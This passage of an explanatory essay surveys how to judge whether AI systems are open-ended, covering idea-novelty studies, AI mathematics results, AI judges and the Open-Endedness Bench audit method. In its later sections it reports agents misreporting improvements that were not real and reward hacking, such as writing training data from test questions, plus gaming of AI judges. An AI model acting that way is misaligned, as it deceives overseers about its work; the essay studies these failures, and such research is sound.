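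On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64. A second set of AI ideas, which one of the researchers picked by hand from the model's output, averaged 5.81. Both differences from the human ideas were statistically significant. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since most of them came up with their ideas specifically for the study.

The reviewers didn't agree much. Si and his co-authors split them in half and compared the two halves' choices of the best and worst ideas. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance and 66% and about 72% at two machine learning conferences. Averages over many such noisy reviews can still be informative, but a laboratory that asked two or three experts about its system would learn very little.

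Another result from the study is more relevant to open-endedness. The model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Each reviewer saw only a few ideas, so they couldn't have noticed the repetition, and they gave individual ideas high marks for novelty. A judge who uses ratings therefore also needs to check how often the system repeats itself, or show each rater a long stretch of its output.

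In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers examined what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on their project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or an AI. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, and the AI ideas lost their earlier advantage. The human ideas scored higher on many measures, though 43 papers are too few to put much weight on that reversal.

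An idea doesn't become less original because someone tries it, so the first ratings must have measured something besides originality. Reviewers of a short proposal have to guess what the finished work would look like, and they seem to have guessed too generously about the AI ideas. This suggests people should rate finished work whenever possible. Having people carry out 300 ideas would take at least 30,000 hours, about 15 years of full-time work for one person. An automated research system carries out its own ideas, so people don't have to do this work before judges rate the results.

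AI models have improved enormously since these studies, so the results are poor evidence about what current systems can invent. They are better evidence about the raters, who probably haven't changed as much.

### Learning from stronger players

If people are the reference, a system that becomes too advanced for anyone to learn from is no longer open-ended. Go is a test of how soon that happens, because AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players in 2016 and programs have remained far ahead of people since.

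Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's preferred move. After superhuman programs appeared, the quality of the players' moves improved significantly. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better play.

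The timing suggests that professionals learned from the programs. But the study used a program to measure quality, which is hard to avoid, so a player who memorised the moves programs usually play would score well without understanding them. Memorising can't easily explain good play in unfamiliar positions, though, and the increase in new moves at least shows that players weren't just repeating old games.

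Hughes and colleagues cite this study when they say that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it. The study analysed games between people, so it doesn't show this directly. It also didn't test whether seeing AlphaGo's earlier strategies helps someone predict its later ones, which the learnability condition requires. It supports the more modest claim that people can learn from a much stronger player.

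In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn new chess concepts from an AI system. They searched the internal workings of the chess-playing version of AlphaZero for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games, and kept only the concepts they could teach to a weaker AI player through examples. Four top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

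The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or luck. The grandmasters also got much more help than the formal definition assumes. In the definition, an observer only sees the artifacts in order, whereas the researchers had extracted the concepts, removed the ones that were hard to teach and chosen good examples. A system might therefore be learnable for people with a good teacher but not for the same people when they only see its output, so the judge should state whether the verdict assumes a teacher.

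Whether people can learn from a system depends on more than its strength. Hughes and colleagues mention an adversarial search that discovered strategies for beating superhuman reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go. These strategies are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### Learning from AI mathematics

Mathematicians in 2026 have faced a harder version of the problem than Go and chess players. Players can study thousands of games under fixed rules, while each new proof may use ideas from a different field.

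The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to send each point in a space to another point. It held that if such a map has an inverse near every point, it has an inverse everywhere and never sends two points to the same place. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the help of the AI model Claude Fable:

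F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Anyone can check by hand that this map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last coordinate is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. To confirm that the map has an inverse near every point, one only needs to compute the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere.

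This short calculation proves the conjecture false without showing why. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, far more than the number of coefficients that can be adjusted.

Tao's post, dated one day after the announcement, presents an explanation that mathematicians had already found. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has the roots 1, 2 and 3, any of them could be the root of the linear factor, so three pairs of factors give the same product and the multiplication has no overall inverse. But it does have a local inverse. If the linear factor has the root 1 and the factors change only slightly, its root will still be the one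 near 1, so the new cubic is enough to identify the new factors.

This construction has too many dimensions, so the next step is to restrict it to a three-dimensional slice. The slice is a curved surface that looks nothing like ordinary three-dimensional space, but a suitable choice of slice is equivalent to that space. Tao can prove this with a calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. So within a day mathematicians understood most of the counterexample, but one step still seemed like a coincidence even to Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Tao also discloses that he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so the observer here was a person with an AI assistant. The same may be true of many human observers from now on.

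In late October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log(n)) for a problem of size n, which grows somewhat more slowly than an exponential function. Lance Fortnow covered the result on 28 October in "The Exponential Time Refutation", on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

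A simpler proof is better evidence of learning than a high rating, because whoever simplifies a proof has to find out which parts of it are necessary. But a human proof that follows an AI proof isn't always evidence of learning. Konstantin Kakaes reported on 20 November in *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column, that a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis was emerging while mathematicians were still racing to verify the AI proof. If the people working on the human proof drew on the AI proof, they learned from it. If they worked independently, their proof shows only that the result was within human reach.

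These were also famous problems, so many experts studied the solutions immediately. Most AI results won't get that much attention. After OpenAI released its 372 papers in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he had no doubt mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas if and when they understood them. When the news about 3-SAT arrived later that month, he joked that results kept coming while people were still struggling to digest the earlier ones.

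A specialist who spent one week on each of the 372 papers would need about seven years to read them all. Mathematicians can divide the work, but then no one person sees enough of it to predict what the next batch will contain. A steady stream of such releases could stop being learnable for any individual, even if someone in the field could follow each paper. This would happen because the papers appeared too quickly, and the judge could solve the problem by giving people more time.

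### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers don't have this speed problem. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents an independent verification in the proof checker Isabelle, published the day the counterexample was announced. Verifications in Lean appeared the same day.

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms and definitions. Someone still has to read the statement and make sure it expresses the original question. Once they have, the checker gives a stronger guarantee of correctness than almost any human referee could, even if nobody understands the proof.

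A proof checker can't replace a human judge of open-endedness. A program could prove that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 2, and so on forever. The checker would accept every proof, but nobody would learn anything after the first few. Proof checkers still help human judges, who can spend their time on the ideas instead of looking for errors.

Judging whether someone has understood a proof requires a different kind of test, which could be modelled on one from software engineering. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) draws on the close mathematical links between proofs and programs to respond to the concern that OpenAI's proofs provide no insight. For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, he recorded programmers thinking aloud during maintenance work to study how they understand code. Maintenance is a good test of understanding because a programmer who changes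 one part of a program has to know what else the change will affect.

A mathematician could face a similar task with the Jacobian counterexample. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, so they might ask whether multiplying two linear polynomials, instead of a linear and a quadratic one, would settle it. Someone who has followed the explanation can work out that this fails, but a certificate from Isabelle does not show why. Multiplying one factor by 1.01 and dividing the other by 1.01 leaves the product unchanged, so very similar pairs of factors could have the same product, and the map would have no inverse even locally. The original construction avoids this by fixing the resultant, a quantity that changes when the factors are rescaled in this way. With two linear factors the resultant stays the same, so fixing it doesn't help.

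The judge could score such answers as right or wrong, which makes the test more objective than asking people whether they feel they understand. But somebody has to understand the proof first to set the question and mark the answers. If no one understands a result yet, the judge would have to wait or, as an alternative Aaronson mentions, leave the understanding to AI models as well.

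## Using AI models as the reference

A laboratory that can't find enough qualified people could ask an AI model to judge its system instead. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that judging open-ended work usually takes expertise and a lot of reviewers' time, and that the record of one long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. Someone reading eight hours a day would need more than three years to read 200 million tokens. A model can read far faster, and it may have learned some of people's taste from training on human writing.

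A model can judge a system from outside, as a human reader would, or it can be part of the system and influence what the system produces next. Hughes and colleagues call a built-in judge a proxy observer. It is meant to steer the system towards things that the external observer will find new and learnable.

### Choosing tasks worth learning

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a way to decide what to practise. One established method picks the tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing fastest. This avoids tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but the agent can get stuck on trivial variations, such as rearranging silverware. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model as a filter. The model receives a list of tasks the agent does well and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next. The program then multiplies the selection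 weight of every task predicted to be boring by 0.001.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring ones (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

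| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks learned | Crafter, interesting tasks learned | BabyAI, tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The filter did almost as well as an "oracle" that already knew which tasks the researchers considered interesting. But this was an easy test of taste, because the boring tasks were repetitions of interesting ones or, in two further experiments, combinations and synonyms of them. The results show that a language model can recognise near-duplicates, which is useful, but they don't show that it can recognise a promising new idea.

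In a third environment, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself, and the agent learned 13 of them. When the agent used learning progress alone, it learned only 2, but its tasks were random sequences of conditions, and most were too hard. GPT-4 may therefore have helped mainly by proposing easier tasks.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each task as computer code, including the simulated world and the reward. The model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards any task it rates as not interestingly new. An agent trains on the remaining tasks, and more generated code checks whether the agent has succeeded. In a study, 50 participants agreed with that code 72.7% of the time. In one run, a simulated robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. A longer run of 200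 rounds skipped the training and assumed that the robot would master every task, so it shows the variety of tasks the model could propose but not whether an agent could learn them.

Faldor and colleagues measured progress by extending Enhanced POET's count of environments created and solved. In their version, a new task counts only if a language model also rates it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. This keeps a slightly rougher obstacle course from counting as much as a new kind of obstacle, as it did under the original measure. The count kept rising for as long as the researchers could afford to run the system, and it rose higher than when the system ran without the interest filter.

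That comparison is partly circular, because a system that discards tasks a language model rates as dull should do well on a test in which a language model rates dullness. The researchers' other measure avoids this problem. They used a separate model to convert each task into a point on a map, then counted how many squares of the map contained a task. The full system covered significantly more squares than the version without the filter. Wide coverage doesn't show that the tasks are interesting, though, since nonsense tasks could also be spread widely.

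Neither system tests novelty and learnability as Hughes and colleagues define them. The agent learns, but the language model that judges whether tasks are interesting stays the same and never has to predict a task before seeing it.

### Comparing each image with earlier ones

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used a vision model to search for open-ended simulations. Their method, ASAL, takes images of a simulation as it runs and passes them to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. The novelty of the image at time T is

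1 − (the highest similarity between image T and any earlier image)

The average over the run is the simulation's open-endedness score. (The paper minimises the average similarity, which is equivalent.) Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that open-endedness is subjective and say that the vision model "embodies the observer".

They scored all 262,144 rule sets in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The Game of Life scored in the top 5%. This is reassuring but not very precise, because the top 5% contains about 13,000 rule sets. The highest-scoring simulations kept changing without freezing or exploding. In a related search for varied simulations, the researchers thought the results found using CLIP looked more diverse than those found by comparing raw pixels.

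Television static shows the advantage over pixels. Two frames of static differ in almost every pixel, but a vision model should represent them similarly because they look alike to people, so ASAL would probably give static a low score. However, ASAL has no learnability condition, so a slideshow of unrelated photographs should score well. The slideshow fails that condition, as the television whose channel keeps changing does, because its earlier pictures don't help anyone predict the next one.

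The score also can't show that a simulation would keep producing new things forever. CLIP describes every image with the same fixed number of values, and the similarity depends only on their relative sizes. For any minimum difference, only finitely many images can all differ from one another by at least that much. If a simulation ran forever, its average score would therefore fall towards zero, even if it kept producing new things. ASAL is better suited to comparing simulations that have run for the same number of steps.

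Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a proxy observer that sets new goals. The language model Gemma-3 receives a video of the simulation and generates a prompt describing what it should look like next, and ASAL searches for settings that produce that. The researchers repeated this eight times from each of nine starting prompts. When the simulation had to match only the latest prompt, its score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 on average, and the average score over all rounds was 0.052. When it had to match every prompt so far, the change was 0.002 ± 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the starting prompt was "a flower", Gemma-3 generated "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

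These scores measure novelty within each simulation, but the method is meant to produce novelty from one simulation to the next. Although the method uses two AI models, Baid and colleagues judged this more relevant kind of novelty themselves, by looking at the images. They found more variety when the simulation had to match only the latest proposal.

### How well models agree with people about novelty

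Research ideas are a harder test for AI judges than simulated kitchens, and in 2026 several teams compared such judges with human experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas for novelty and five other qualities. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none), and the model GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59.

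*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared an AI judge with three doctoral students who rated 20 ideas. On two measures of novelty, the judge's ratings correlated with the students' average rating at 0.68 and 0.50, while the students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.42 and 0.14. This comparison favours the judge, because an average of three ratings contains less noise than a single rating. A fourth student as reliable as the others would be expected to correlate with the same average at about 0.54 and 0.22. The judge still did better than that, but 20 ideas is a very small sample.

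*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) found that a judge's novelty scores differed from individual experts' scores by 1.70 points on average, about as much as the experts' scores differed from one another (1.73). A judge can achieve this without distinguishing good ideas from bad ones. Suppose two experts give one idea 3 and 7 and another idea 4 and 8, so they differ by 4 points each time. A judge that gave every idea 5.5 would differ from them by only 2 points on average.

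*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that AI models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything as acceptable. A judge like this would be poor at detecting when a research system starts to run out of ideas, because the later ideas would still get respectable scores.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges and found that small changes to the wording of the prompt caused large swings in accuracy. The swings were larger when the judges assessed model-written ideas alongside human ones, which is the more relevant case for an automated research system.

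Both sets of findings can be true. An AI judge with a strong model and a suitable prompt can agree with experts about as much as they agree with each other, which is rather little, but a laboratory can't assume that its own judge will. It would have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of its system's results, and repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

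### Cases on which people disagree

Agreement between models and people also depends on which items they judge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which learn to predict human preferences) and four models prompted to act as judges. Correlations with the human average fell substantially on the answers people disagreed about most, and also fell on answers of similar quality.

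Any judge would show part of this drop. When answers all have average ratings between 3.4 and 3.6, they differ little in quality, so chance has more influence on their ranking. The study also measured the quality of short answers, not the novelty of research, and the models it used as judges are now old. Still, the reviewers' low agreement in the study of human and AI ideas showed that disputed cases are common in research. An average rating hides such disputes, so a laboratory that uses a model to predict average ratings should also report how widely human opinions vary.

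### Judges that share the system's training

If a system and the model judging it learned from much of the same text, they may have the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose a research system reinvents a method from an obscure paper whose contents neither model learned. The system could present the method as new, and the judge could mistakenly label it as new too.

Jiang and colleagues found signs that models from different companies resemble one another. When they gave the same request to pairs of models, the average similarity of the answers was between 71% and 82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline for this comparison was answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas still exceeded the original study's similarity threshold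 of 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases.

Some of the effect survived this criticism. The original answers passed the threshold two to three times as often as the answers with different ideas. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the models are unusually uniform, because nobody collected human answers to the same requests. People may also often compare time to a river.

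Similar writing doesn't prove that models make the same mistakes when they judge. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When models compared research questions, they tended to break ties in favour of the model-written ones. In a sample of 50, human experts in the same fields disagreed strongly with the models about which questions were non-obvious. The experts noted that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. Shared training could explain the models' preference, but they may have just rewarded a familiar style.

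An AI judge that predicts artifacts, as the formal definition requires, could underestimate their novelty. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. A judge with the same training as the system might predict its results unusually well and find less novelty than a human specialist would.

Using a judge from another company may help a little, but the similarities between companies' models suggest that it won't be enough. The laboratory could test for blind spots by rewriting some findings from little-known older papers and mixing them with the system's results. The share of these older findings that the judge labeled new would roughly show how often it mistakes old ideas for new ones.

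### Checking the record of a run

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, give the AI judge a narrower job. Their method, from October 2026, reads only the execution record, which contains an agent's actions, the results it received and its written notes. It uses no reference answers or final scores. The judge never gives an overall opinion of a run. The method works in four stages:

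1. A program converts the record into a standard format.
2. The judge reads five steps at a time and picks out actions, such as a check of a stated expectation, and propositions, such as a belief or a prediction. It has to quote the record each time, and the program discards any quotation that doesn't match exactly.
3. The judge answers closed questions, such as whether a particular check tests a particular proposition. It answers each one three times, and the majority decides.
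4. The program connects propositions to the actions that tested them, which produces a graph, and calculates the scores by counting.

Only the result of an action that the agent really carried out can support or refute a proposition, so an agent gets no credit for writing that it has confirmed something. Most scores use the formula

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

In one run, the agent made 59 checks, of which 33 changed the status of a claim it had made. It launched 62 experiments, and for 30 of them it read the result and reached a verdict that it didn't later withdraw. Its score for experiments is the average of 33/59 and 30/62, or 0.52. It also dealt properly with all three of its ideas that the evidence contradicted, but it gets no score for revision because the method requires at least five such cases.

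Four scores measure competence, covering evidence, experiments, revision and the absence of reward hacking (here, manipulating the evaluation). Six other measures describe an agent's style without ranking it. One of them is whether the agent states hypotheses before testing them.

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs across 12 tasks. Agents trained small language models in 91 runs, designed computer chips in 20, and tried to speed up the training of a language model in 8. In the chip and speed tasks, logs of the actual results made it possible to check the agents' own verdicts on 460 experiments.

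| What the agent concluded | Real improvements, training speed | Real improvements, chip design |
|---|---|---|
| The result was an improvement | 16% | 29% |
| The result was not an improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No stated verdict | 3% | 31% |

Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real, meaning that they beat the run's best result so far. In the speed task, results that the agents called improvements were still much more likely to be real improvements than other results were. In chip design, they were no more likely to be real than results on which the agent gave no verdict. Mistaken claims also affected later work in the speed task, where 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that hadn't happened.

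The method did well on an outside check for cheating. The auditors of the benchmark that supplied the training runs had ruled on 90 of them and found cheating in 11. The method flagged 10 of those 11. It flagged 23 runs in total, but the other 13 aren't necessarily false alarms, because it also covers misconduct that the auditors weren't looking for, such as repeating an experiment and keeping the luckiest result.

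When the same judge model scored a record twice, the median difference was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two different judge models scored the same record, it was 0.08, though that figure comes from only 12 chip-design records. Some scores varied much more than these medians. Changing the judge model changed the evidence score by 0.16 on average, about as much as the typical difference between two agent models on the training tasks (0.15). A ranking of agents on that score could therefore depend on which model is the judge.

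The method also depends on what agents write down, because unwritten reasoning looks the same in the record as no reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for experiments, and the paper attributes such low scores to records that omit the model's reasoning.

Despite its name, *Open-Endedness Bench* measures how well an agent conducts research, not whether it keeps producing new ideas. An agent could test every claim carefully long after it had run out of new ideas. One of the benchmark's style measures comes closest to measuring novelty. For it, the judge decides whether a new idea differs substantially from what the run has already settled, so an idea that is decades old can still pass.

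On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. The laboratory could track the same count to see how long its own system keeps producing new ideas, but someone would have to check whether the ideas were also new to the field.

### Learning to please the judge

A proxy observer has a further problem because its verdicts affect what the system does. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They expect any model of interestingness to develop faults if someone trains a task generator to satisfy it. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC didn't test this because they used such a model only to choose or filter tasks, not to train the generator.

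Filtering ideas by a judge's ratings inflates the scores of those selected, even if the system learns nothing about the judge. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate with an expert's at 0.59, as GPT-6 Astra's did, and a system picks the idea the judge rates highest out of 1,000. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution, that idea will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in the judge's ratings, but only about 1.9 in the expert's. The idea is still good, but the judge's score exaggerates how good.

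A system that did learn could do worse, by finding features that raise the score without making the ideas any newer. The imitation research gaps that experts noticed are a likely example. There is little direct evidence about novelty judges, but *Open-Endedness Bench* reports how agents exploited other scores. It counted 24 instances of reward hacking by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In 22 of them, the agent had written training data from test questions, typically after looking up which ones it had failed. Agents did not cheat in any of the 15 runs on a mathematics test that gave them no such opportunity.

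Shi and colleagues designed their own method to resist manipulation, mainly by giving no credit for unsupported statements. But they studied agents that didn't know about the method, and they name deliberate optimisation against the scores as the next test. The median run also needs 652 calls to the judge, so using the method as a training reward would take a lot of compute.

Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the judge regularly with human feedback. The laboratory could also keep a second judge outside the system and ask people to rate a random sample of results every month. If the first judge's ratings kept rising while people's ratings stayed flat, the system would probably be learning to produce whatever that judge rates highly.

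### Whether a system can be its own observer

The definition by Hughes and colleagues allows a system to observe itself. It could produce a series of artifacts that surprise it and also help it predict later ones. If it uses what it learns to improve, it becomes its own proxy observer. Their example is AlphaGo, which trains by playing against itself. Its search finds moves that challenge its current strategy, and it learns from them. They compare this to a person who has a series of "Eureka moments", each building on the last.

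Self-observation needs stricter rules than the definition states. A program that doesn't use real randomness or outside input could run a copy of itself, see its next artifact in advance and never be surprised. A self-modifying system could also change what it tries to predict, although the definition requires the loss to stay fixed. The system's own reports would also be weak evidence. The agents in *Open-Endedness Bench* were usually wrong when they reported an improvement, and an improvement is easier to check than novelty.

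The laboratory could avoid relying on such reports by saving a copy of its system every month. Each copy would predict later results without being able to run the system ahead, and a separate program would score the predictions with a loss chosen before the run. The laboratory could check the scores for novelty and learnability, but the verdict would hold only when the observer is the system itself. Hughes and colleagues expect that a superhuman AI with a better memory than people might still judge itself open-ended long after people had stopped learning from it.

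## Reading a verdict from a run that ends

A laboratory that tests its system on saved copies or human readers gets a finite set of prediction errors, but the definition by Hughes and colleagues describes a sequence that never ends. This mismatch causes a different problem for each of the definition's two conditions.

Novelty requires that every artifact eventually be followed by a less predictable one, so no finite run can show whether the condition holds. Suppose the laboratory has 300 results and result 250 was the hardest to predict. It can't conclude that novelty has failed, because result 301 or result 10,000 might be harder. Nor could it conclude that novelty holds if result 300 were the hardest, because there may never be a harder one.

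A run that ends can refute learnability but can't prove it, because learnability requires every prediction to improve as the observer sees more. If people who have read 100 results predict result 200 worse on average than people who have read only 50, the system isn't learnable for them. One unlucky guess isn't enough to show this, because the condition concerns expected losses.

A mathematician can prove whether a system as simple as a random walk meets both conditions. Nobody can do that for an automated research system, so its judge has to rely on runs that end.

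### Setting a horizon

Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition for all t and T before a horizon, τ. They don't say whether the less predictable artifact, T′, must also come before τ. If it can come after τ, the judge still can't check the condition. If it must come before τ, every system fails, because when T is the last artifact before τ, no later one qualifies.

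Exempting the last artifact doesn't help much. With a horizon of 300 artifacts, each of the first 299 would need a harder one after it. The hardest artifact can't have a harder one after it, so it would have to be the last, and if it is, all the others pass. The verdict would therefore depend only on whether the last artifact is the hardest, and stopping a day earlier could change it.

A practical test should instead check whether artifacts are still getting harder for a frozen observer towards the end of the run. Such a trend supports a weaker claim than the definition requires, and the judge should say so.

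The judge also has to decide how small a rise in the loss still counts. If the loss has a maximum, this choice limits how long novelty can last, so the measure can only support a finite verdict. For example, if the loss runs from 0 to 100 and only a rise of at least 2 points above the previous record counts, a frozen observer can see at most 50 such rises.

### Filling in a table of losses

The judge can carry out the test in six steps.

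1. Before the run, write down the artifacts, the loss, the observer, the horizon and the smallest rise that counts. State the horizon as a number of artifacts or an amount of computing, because a month on twice as many machines is a longer run.
2. Save copies of the observer at several points, such as after 10, 20 and 40 artifacts. If the observers are people, use separate groups who have read different amounts.
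3. Run several copies of the system that differ only in their random numbers. In each run, have every frozen observer predict the same later artifacts.
4. Average the losses over the runs and enter them in a table, with a row for each t and a column for each T. Record the uncertainty of each average.
5. Read the rows from left to right for novelty (rising losses) and the columns from top to bottom for learnability (falling losses).
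6. Look for a plateau in the last few columns. If the rows are still rising, report that they rose up to the horizon and make no claim about what happens later.

Doubling T from one column to the next helps show whether the loss is still rising. A loss that rises by the same amount with every doubling climbs more and more slowly as T grows, so it can look like a plateau if the columns use equally spaced values of T.

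The following table uses invented numbers. The loss runs from 0 to 100, each average is uncertain by about 2 points, and the first version of the run stops after 200 artifacts.

| Observer frozen after | Artifact 50 | Artifact 100 | Artifact 200 | Artifact 400 | Artifact 800 | Artifact 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 artifacts | 35 | 44 | 52 | 56 | 57 | 56 |
| 20 artifacts | 28 | 38 | 47 | 51 | 51 | 52 |
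| 40 artifacts | 15 | 27 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| 200 artifacts | – | – | – | 24 | 25 | 24 |

To a judge who saw only the first 200 artifacts, the system would look open-ended, because every row rises and every column falls. In the longer run, the columns still fall, but no row rises by more than the uncertainty after artifact 400. The last row is the clearest example. An observer who has seen 200 artifacts still makes errors, but artifact 1,600 is no harder to predict than artifact 400. The system is learnable up to this horizon but has stopped being novel.

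The number of runs needed can be a serious obstacle. Suppose the standard deviation of the losses between runs is twice the rise the judge wants to detect. The judge then needs about 63 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise between two entries in a row, if their losses vary independently. Averaging over neighbouring artifacts reduces that number, but only if their losses don't all go up and down together.

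Even if a table passes, the system may be drifting aimlessly or, as Zhu and Van Roy object, may not be getting better at anything. The judge needs to check for each separately.

### The verdicts of 2024

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues gave verdicts on four examples, with people as the main observers. Without tables of losses, they argued from published results and from how the systems work.

Hughes and colleagues judged AlphaGo open-ended but narrow, taking its successive strategies in training as the artifacts. It won with moves that expert players found improbable. They say it kept finding strategies that beat even a person who had learned from its earlier ones. They extend the verdict to similar programs for chess, StarCraft II and other games. But such programs can't by themselves produce science that combines insights from different fields.

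The verdict that AlphaGo is open-ended needs a time horizon, but none is given. If the loss is how often a frozen player loses to AlphaGo, it reaches its maximum once AlphaGo wins every game, and later versions can't raise it. A judge who predicted individual moves could keep finding novelty for longer, but Go is finite, with at most 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) ways to arrange stones on the board. The evidence supports calling AlphaGo open-ended over a finite horizon that covers its training.

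AdA is an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and its training process favours the tasks from which it can learn most. The artifacts are saved versions of the agent, and a person tries to predict what each version can do. Hughes and colleagues judged AdA open-ended over a horizon of about one month of training, after which novelty starts to level off. They expected that with ten times as much computing it would almost certainly no longer qualify. They inferred the plateau from AdA's training results, so it shows that the agent gains fewer new abilities, which isn't quite the same as people finding its abilities easier to predict.

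Their third example, POET, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. It sometimes moves an agent to a different course, so agents eventually cross courses that direct training couldn't prepare them for. Hughes and colleagues judged POET open-ended until its agents can cross every terrain its course encoding allows. The later count of courses created and solved is consistent with this, since its growth slowed in the original POET. Their argument for learnability is weaker. They say a course's ancestors are a good guide to its current features because each change is small, but a random walk's last position is also a good guide to its next one.

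The negative example was foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on huge amounts of data. An observer who can model a fixed dataset eventually has nothing left to learn, as with television static. Hughes and colleagues added that the limits of such a model show in narrow subjects, such as planning tasks.

### Models that run experiments

AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so their failures at planning in 2024 are no longer good evidence. The argument about fixed datasets still holds for an observer powerful enough to predict the dataset and everything the AI model can compute from it, but it never ruled out novelty for people. A proof may surprise every mathematician even though it follows from textbook definitions, because nobody had worked it out before.

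The argument is also weaker once a model can use tools. An agent that runs an experiment receives a result that may not be in its training data, and one with a memory can use that result in the next experiment. Hughes and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that a model's context, the text it is processing, could in principle let it recombine ideas in an open-ended way if something external checked their validity. They also noted that developers periodically retrain models on new data.

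*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth et al., 2025) places models with memory and self-evolving agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. It calls this whole range "open-ended AI" for brevity, so the label doesn't mean a system has met the definition. The judge now has to examine the whole system, including its memory, its tools and whatever scores its results.

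### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests whether its changes help.

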